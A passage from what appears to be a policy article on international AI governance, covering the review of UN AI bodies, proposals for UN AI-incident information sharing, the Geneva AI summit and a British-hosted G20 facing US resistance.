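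Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review them only in 2027 or 2028. They could then give the bodies more power to develop norms. The Assembly could do this by majority vote, though Oweke thinks persuading Washington to invest in the UN would be "extremely uphill". Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN detect AI incidents and share information about them, so that countries don't each have to build their own monitoring systems. Any member could propose a resolution on this without waiting for the review.

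Switzerland holds the next AI summit in Geneva in June. The hosts do not need every participant's approval, because France published the Paris declaration with the names of only those who accepted it. They could bring back the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul and see who signs. The list of signatories would be a more useful record than another text that everyone can endorse. The hosts may prefer milder language that Washington will accept, as happened in New Delhi.

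Britain's G20 summit in Manchester follows in December. Burnham needs every member's consent there, and Washington has already asked the group not to govern AI. The other members issued a leaders' declaration without the United States when it boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, but the declaration did not change American policy. Officials negotiate most of a G20 text in the months before the leaders arrive, so Burnham will probably know by the autumn whether Trump will accept even a common definition of a serious AI incident.
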